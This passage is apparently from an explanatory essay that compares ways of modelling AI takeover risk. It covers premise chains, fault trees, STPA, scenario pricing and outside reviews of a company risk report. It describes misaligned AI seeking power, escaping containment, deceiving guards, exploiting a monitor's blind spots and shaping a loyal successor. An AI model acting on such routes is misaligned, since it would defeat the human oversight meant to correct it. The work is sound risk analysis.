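| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
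| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

AI takeover happens at the fifth premise, so Carlsmith's original figure for takeover was slightly higher than his figure for catastrophe.

He gave his two lowest estimates, both 40 percent, to the third and fifth premises, for different reasons. On the third, he argued that developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and that they can limit both its abilities and its surroundings. He still expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of disempowering humanity, and that people might respond effectively after a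 disaster of that size.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for each premise. Faster AI progress could account for a change of about this size. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent. The estimate should probably be higher still, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to build safe systems, which makes the third premise more likely.

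When a threat model multiplies the probabilities of its premises, doubling one probability doubles the total. The probability of Carlsmith's sixth premise can hardly rise, but those of the third and fifth could each more than double, so evidence about those two could raise his estimate most. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as claims that researchers can compare with evidence. For example, it adds the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use.

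Carlsmith knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it by rewriting his six-premise argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent, as before. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

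### DeepMind's classification

Carlsmith's chain leaves open how an AI system would come to have the wrong objectives. "Clarifying AI X-risk" (2022), by a safety team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reviews published threat models and classifies them by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to catastrophe. This classification shows how the threat models differ but does not estimate a probability.

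The team used two main technical causes. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake, as when policing software reduces complaints by making them harder to file. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training, as with the agent that went to the coin's old location. The two causes need different remedies. A better measure of crime would improve the policing software. The coin agent's reward was already correct, so it needed more varied training instead.

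The two main paths to catastrophe are power-seeking by misaligned systems, as in Clippy's story, and harmful interactions among many systems, as in Critch's production web.

DeepMind's team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, since many of their threat models contain similar arguments. The team also wrote a threat model that all its members found plausible. In it, developers reach AGI largely by scaling up existing methods, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both contribute to misalignment, and the resulting system seeks power and no one stops it in time.

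*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by team member Rohin Shah, splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people build AGI, and a risk model, which explains how AGI leads to catastrophe. Shah argues that both should refer to the same kind of AGI. Otherwise, researchers might devise a remedy for a danger that the systems people actually build don't pose.

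*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* criticizes DeepMind's classification for treating the technical causes in some threat models too crudely. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4's misalignment has two causes. Its training rewards answers that merely look honest, which is specification gaming, and it also develops drives that helped it succeed at its tasks, which is closer to goal misgeneralization. A developer who fixed only one cause might still have a misaligned system.

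### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and works down through its causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two events are independent and have probabilities p and q, the rules are:

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

The OR rule calculates the chance that at least one of two events happens by subtracting the chance that neither happens from one. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale study of this kind in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident from the failures that could cause one.

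Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. An AND gate joins six conditions:

1. Such an AI is possible.
2. Someone builds the first version.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
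5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The first three conditions come close to describing a takeover. Barrett and Baum assume that losing power to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe, so their top event also requires the other three.

Barrett and Baum combine the tree with an influence diagram, which shows how decisions affect the chances of events. For example, a review board could require every project to contain its AI. They give no probabilities, but a reader can add some to see how the model works. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that developers use no containment for a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that it escapes if they do. Under the OR rule, the chance that containment fails is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent. If a review board cut the chance of no containment to 10 percent, the chance of failure would fall to 28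 percent.

The board's effect on the overall risk depends on the next gate up. Barrett and Baum write that containment as a whole fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the superintelligence is not contained. Their next sentence explains this as an AI that takes off *and* then escapes, which would be an AND gate. Suppose the limits on self-improvement have an 80 percent chance of failing:

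| Gate | Containment fails without the board | With the board |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 35% | 22% |
| OR | 89% | 86% |

The board removes more than a third of the risk at this point in the tree with an AND gate, but less than a twentieth with an OR gate. Choosing the wrong gate can therefore matter more than a large error in a probability.

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave some other gates undecided and label them "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts improving itself, such as making its goals stable. If any one measure is enough for safety, the group fails only when all four do, which has a 0.8 percent chance if each measure has an illustrative 30 percent chance of failing. If all four are needed, a single failure is enough, and the chance rises to 76 percent. An analyst who was completely unsure could give each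 reading even odds and get 38 percent, but that average would hide the importance of how the measures work together.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2022) expanded an earlier map of key disagreements in AI alignment into a larger diagram. The diagram connects questions about how people might build human-level AI, how suddenly AI might improve, whether trained systems will acquire goals of their own, whether safety research will help, and how people might lose control. The project's software can accept probabilities, but its main product is the diagram. Someone who changes their mind about sudden progress can use it to see which of their other views should change too.

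### Hazards, barriers and unsafe decisions

Safety engineers often separate a hazard (a possible source of harm) from the event that releases it and the consequence that follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this for six kinds of AI risk and includes a flowchart for each. Its model of sudden loss of control uses the pathway from *AI 2027*.

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
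|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AI systems that can do many kinds of work |
| Event | The AI builds and uses weapons | AI displaces human workers |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |

The remedies differ partly because the hazards differ. People can try to prevent a misaligned superintelligence, but they want AI that can do useful work. However, each flowchart follows only one scenario and gives no probabilities, so it can't show how much an intervention would reduce the total risk.

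In a standard failure-mode analysis, engineers list each part of a machine, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. They usually score each failure for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, adapts this method without the scores to identify which barriers would have to fail, including alignment, testing, containment, government, emergency intervention and, finally, recovery. It treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints and requires separate evidence for each step toward them, so proof that an AI could cause a disaster would not count as proof that people couldn't recover from it.

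It also rejects any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every kind of AI risk. A malicious person could do enormous harm with a system that has almost no autonomy, but such a formula would wrongly rate that risk near zero.

Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents at MIT, therefore looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each action a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. In the story of the California engineer, the manager controls the decision to shut down the model:

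| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The manager never orders a shutdown |
| The action itself causes harm | The shutdown also turns off the logs that would reveal the escaped copies |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager waits a week, and copies escape |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Staff stop searching after finding the first copy |

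The analyst then asks why each could happen. The engineer reported the problem, the off switch worked, and the manager reasonably wanted more data. The danger came from a rule that let the model keep running while people gathered that data. The analysis produces a list of these weaknesses and the requirements that would prevent them, such as an automatic pause after any report of unauthorized work.

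In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published argument for the safety of a system meant to control a possibly misaligned AI. He found that the method can identify causes that a less systematic analysis may miss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends STPA for harms that arise from feedback and interactions, so it is a natural choice for stories of gradual takeover.

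### Recent probabilistic assessments

Probabilistic risk assessment combines trees, evidence and expert judgment to estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Jackson and colleagues recount that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it to AI in 2025. Assessors using the adapted framework systematically examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Because AI lacks the long failure records engineers use to calculate exact rates, assessors give each risk a level within a band and write down their assumptions.

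Murray and colleagues (2025) quantify the risk from a chosen scenario. They estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. To turn test results into probabilities, they ask experts how a model's score on a benchmark would change the chance that each step succeeds. They then run many simulations to get a range for the yearly damage.

A companion study applied this method to criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. In cybersecurity, analysts can start from a shared catalog of the steps attackers take, built from real attacks, but Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

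### Guessed numbers and false independence

The arithmetic in these models is sound, but many of the numbers are guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. Insurers can test a flood model against past floods, but there has been no AI takeover to test these models against. Sarma and colleagues find a similar weakness in forecasts of AGI and want independent teams to test the most influential models, as such teams do in climate science.

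Some modelers use language models to simulate experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system that poses it. This circularity would be worst for takeover, where the question is whether such systems can be trusted.

Carlsmith argues that his numbers communicate better than phrases like "significant risk", since readers can say exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that building a model exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence before anyone enters a number. They also suggest building several models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of the risk and still rank safety measures in the same order.

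This is a good defense of using the models to choose between safety measures. It is less convincing when a government wants to know whether the risk is below some limit, because then the size of the risk matters. Even the ranking of safety measures can depend on the model's structure. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the review board might rank near the top with an AND gate and near the bottom with an OR gate.

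A threat model can also wrongly treat the steps of an attack as independent. As with the steps of a story, ignoring shared causes can make its risk estimate much too high or too low. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume independence, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

Modelers can reply that the mathematics doesn't require assuming independence. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent shared causes directly. But a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Someone has to estimate those relationships too, often with no data. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong case for keeping models small.

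### Timing, opponents and missing causes

Most of these models describe a single moment or period. Carlsmith's estimate covers every year to 2070, so it would be the same whether all the danger came in 2030 or in 2069, although people would need to prepare very differently. Barrett and Baum recognize that an AI built earlier might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but that people would have had less time to make it safe. Their tree cannot show this trade-off. Modelers could add a date to each event or update the model often, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts doubt the field has enough money and staff to keep up with AI.

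The hardest problem is an opponent who adapts. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it. Engineers can expect a valve that fails once in a thousand uses to fail at roughly the same rate next year. But if a monitor misses one attempted escape in a thousand, an AI that learns which kind it misses could use that kind every time, and the right probability of a miss to enter in the tree would then be close to one.

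Barrett and Baum reply that established methods apply because AI risk still consists of events, conditions and interactions between people and technology. They are right about the diagrams, which can include an AI that escapes by deceiving its guards, but established methods are less well suited to estimating failure rates. Modelers can simulate attackers and defenders who respond to each other, or pay testers to try to defeat a safeguard. Both approaches would give better estimates than accident records, but only for opponents about as clever as the simulated attackers or the testers.

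Finally, a model's total risk estimate excludes any cause that nobody listed. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith says the same of his own estimate and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit his premises. But the total is a lower bound only if the probabilities assigned to the listed routes aren't too high.

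Barrett and Baum deal with missing causes by adding a box marked "other" to many of their branches. An analyst has to give the box a probability above zero, so the calculation includes causes the model doesn't list, but a safety team can't use the box to work out what to look for.

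## Turning a story into a structured risk assessment

Most takeover stories don't include probabilities, but an analyst can still turn one into a threat model by keeping only the events that the ending depends on and making each one a box in a fault tree. The race ending of *AI 2027* is a good one to practice on because most of its plot can be left out.

### The race ending in five steps

The event at the top of the tree is an AI takeover, so the boxes below it only need to cover how AI gains control and why people can't take it back. The killing in mid-2030 isn't one of them, since people have already lost by then. That leaves five steps, all of which must happen:

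| Step | In the race ending | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A misaligned system automates AI research | Agent-4 does OpenBrain's research | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2. Warnings don't stop its use | The committee votes 6–4 to continue | 0.6 | 30% |
| 3. It shapes its successor | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to be loyal to it | 0.5 | 15% |
| 4. People hand over authority | Governments trust Agent-5 and let AI run factories | 0.7 | 10.5% |
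| 5. The AI can survive without people | Robots do the work that keeps it running | 0.5 | 5.25% |

The probabilities are pure invention. No study or expert supplied them, and they are here only to show how the arithmetic works.

Some events that aren't necessary steps still affect the probabilities. For example, the theft of Agent-2 has no box, but it helps DeepCent keep up. This gives the committee a reason to keep using Agent-4, which makes the second step more likely. OpenBrain's decision to let its models reason in lists of numbers has a similar effect, because it leaves the safety team with weaker evidence.

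The story also gives only one route to the third step, in which Agent-4 deliberately designs its successor. In another route, OpenBrain's staff might design the successor themselves but train it on work that Agent-4 produced, and it might pick up Agent-4's goals without anyone planning this. Suppose the second route has a 0.3 chance of working and is independent of the first. By the OR rule, the chance that at least one works is

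1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65

and the chance of takeover becomes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.068, or about 6.8 percent.

The two routes might well not be independent, since careless checks on training would make both more likely to work. If the second route worked only when the first did, it would add nothing, and the total would stay at 5.25 percent. If the two routes never both worked, the third step would have a probability of 0.8 and the total would be 8.4 percent.

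Even these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the original five numbers. Lowering each by 0.1 gives a total of 1.9 percent, and raising each by 0.1 gives 12.1 percent. The total also covers only takeovers that go through these five steps. Sable steals its own weights, and the production web doesn't require a misaligned researcher, so these two scenarios would need separate branches.

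### What the tree adds

Converting the story into a tree makes it cover more futures. The slowdown ending, for example, is the branch where the first step happens and the second doesn't. With the invented figures, that branch has a 20 percent chance (0.5 × 0.4).

The tree also contains branches that the story doesn't follow. In one of them, the first four steps happen but the fifth doesn't, so AI systems hold authority over governments while still relying on human workers. With even odds on the fifth step, this branch is exactly as likely as the takeover. A writer could turn it into a new story to explore whether those workers would have a realistic chance of forcing the AI systems out, and whether they would want to.

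An analyst can use the tree to estimate how much a safeguard would help and to see when it covers only part of a step. Suppose OpenBrain bars Agent-4 from design work, which halves the chance of the deliberate route from 0.5 to 0.25. The total risk falls by only about a quarter, from 6.8 to 5.0 percent, because the second route is still open. Someone who had read only the story might expect the risk to halve. The tree doesn't show which step to work on, since that depends on how far a real measure could lower each number, and at what cost.

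Finally, people can attach evidence to a particular step and see how much of that step it supports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. One is that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. This is evidence only for the automation half of the first step, because a model can do a lot of research without being misaligned.

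Another item on Calvin's list is relevant to the second step. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were mainly the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's explanation may have been largely right, and OpenBrain's committee faces the same kind of doubt about Agent-4.

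### What the tree loses

The tree doesn't show how long events take. If robots took ten years instead of one to replace human workers, people would have nine more years to notice the danger and act, but the fifth box would look the same. An analyst could lower the box's probability, but would first have to go back to the story to work out what people would do in those years.

The tree also leaves out motives. The second box gives a probability of 0.6 but doesn't mention DeepCent. Suppose a treaty that slowed China's progress would cut that probability to 0.3. The tree shows that this would halve the risk, but only someone who knew why the committee voted as it did would think of seeking a treaty with China.

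The most important thing lost is how people and AI systems respond to each other. Suppose OpenBrain introduces much tougher tests, which cut the second probability from 0.6 to 0.3. In the tree with one route, the risk would fall from 5.25 to 2.6 percent if nothing else changed. But a system that passes tougher tests also earns more trust, so governments might be more willing to give it authority. If that raised the fourth probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the risk would fall only to 3.4 percent. Someone has to notice this connection before adding it to the tree. The introduction to *AI 2027* gives finding such connections as a reason for writing the scenario, since "painting the whole picture" led the team to ones they hadn't considered.

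### Letting someone else set the numbers

Writers may become overconfident in their own plots, so it would be better for someone else to fill in the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that an independent group with insurance experience price the risks those stories describe.

The proposal extends a method the U.S. government already uses to assess terrorism risk. In its 2024 request for data, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program gave insurers a story about an attack with radioactive material in Atlanta, including the street corner, hour and wind direction. No such attack had ever happened. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The program asked mainly about losses, while Carpenter and colleagues also want to know how likely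 the event is.

In this procedure, an agency (which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit) writes one story. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate the chance of the event over a given period and the damage it would do. They also monitor real events and update their estimates of those events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, then starts another. The most useful stories include a moment when a different decision would have prevented the loss, such as the committee's vote in the race ending, because readers can then look for ways to bring about that decision.

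A simple model shows what the stories are supposed to contribute. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves an event from the last group to the second. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and does average damage ξ, the expected loss from it is λ × ξ a year, and the losses from different types add up. An analyst who doesn't use the procedure might still think of some of the imagined catastrophes. If π is the chance of thinking of a given type, the analyst will on average underestimate the yearly loss from that type by

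(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose a catastrophe happens once in 200 years and does $400 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 25 percent chance of thinking of it would, on average, leave out $1.5 billion of that annual loss.

The formula supports the procedure less than it may seem to, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate instead of the true risk, which nobody knows. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average to zero. If frightening stories consistently led them to overestimate it, each new story would make the total less accurate.

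Carpenter and colleagues argue that independence matters because underwriters who didn't write a story can approach it skeptically and decide that it would almost never happen. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, they add, one wildly inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

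The model assumes that the two groups are independent, but separate offices might not be enough to make them so. The underwriters would still have to read the story and could anchor on it, so the agency should ask them how likely that general type of event is before showing them the story.

Carpenter and colleagues support the idea with mathematics and examples, without a trial on real underwriters, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. Several questions would come up quickly:

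- **How much of the story has to come true.** A bomb on a different corner of Atlanta would surely count as the same kind of event. It is less clear whether a takeover without a committee would count as the race ending.
- **How catastrophes affect each other.** The basic model treats them as arriving independently, although damage to a power grid, for example, could set off a financial crisis.
- **Who reads the published stories.** A misaligned AI could learn which attacks people are prepared for and choose one that nobody has imagined. Keeping some stories secret would help, but would also make it harder for experts to share what they know.

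Takeover is an especially hard case. Underwriters know what buildings and medical care cost, but humanity's control over its own future has no market price, and no insurer would remain to pay a claim. The method looks more promising for smaller events on the way to a takeover, such as a company losing control of one of its models for a month. An insurer could estimate the losses from those events, and some may happen often enough to test the estimates.

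### Risk modeling in the EU's code of practice

AI companies can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Features relevant to selecting risks include how fast the harm would happen, whether it would cascade, and whether people could reverse it. A takeover would, by definition, be very hard to reverse.

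The code defines risk modeling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a model could cause a systemic risk, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. By this definition, the five steps of the race ending would count as risk modeling even without their probabilities. A story could supply the pathway, but the definition doesn't require dates, characters or a plot. The paper also quotes a more demanding definition, which includes detailed step-by-step scenarios that analysts can use to estimate probabilities.

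The code avoids the more common term "threat modeling" because it has a special meaning in cybersecurity. This also helps in practice, because "threat" suggests an attacker, and a company that looked only for attackers could miss a gradual loss of control in which every system is doing its job.

A definition doesn't guarantee a good assessment. A company could draw a plausible pathway for each risk, give every step a reassuring rating, and still be wrong about all of them. Outsiders could detect the errors only if they saw enough of the evidence.

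### What METR could and couldn't confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one such assessment, and it has had an outside review. It describes specific pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, argues for eight claims, and then assesses each pathway. The claims work like a fault tree in reverse, because each gives a reason to think that some part of the route to catastrophe is blocked.

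Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of what they do. If they did, it considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The report's seventh claim is that the threat modeling is sufficient, meaning roughly that it covers every important pathway.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the first of these claims. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent. Both figures are invented, since Anthropic states these likelihoods only in words. The chance that hidden misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail against it is then 2 percent × 40 percent, or 0.8 percent. If the evidence could only bring the chance of hidden misalignment down to 20 percent, the result would be 8 percent.

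Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

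So the review supports Anthropic's conclusion about one set of models at one time, but undercuts much of Anthropic's reasoning for it. It gives little reassurance about later models. If the risk is low because AI can't yet carry out the later steps of a takeover, it will rise as AI becomes more capable, unless safeguards or alignment improve too. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it lists among the limitations of its assessment that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

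The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic gave them supported the argument, but they had no way to look for evidence Anthropic had missed.

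For its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much better access, including extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the danger is still low. In the five-step tree, the second finding would raise the estimate for the first step without directly changing the other four.

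### Which form suits which task

| Task | Most useful form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding steps and connections that nobody has listed | Narrative scenario | Follows one path among many |
| Comparing routes and the effects of safeguards | Fault tree | Leaves out timing and motives |
| Studying how people might respond | Tabletop exercise | Depends on the players and the starting situation |
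| Checking beliefs against events | Forecast with a date and a clear outcome | Doesn't explain why the event would happen |
| Estimating losses from something that has never happened | Story priced by independent underwriters | Untested for AI |
| Deciding whether a particular model is safe to use now | Pathway-based assessment with outside review | Soon out of date, and only as good as the reviewers' access |
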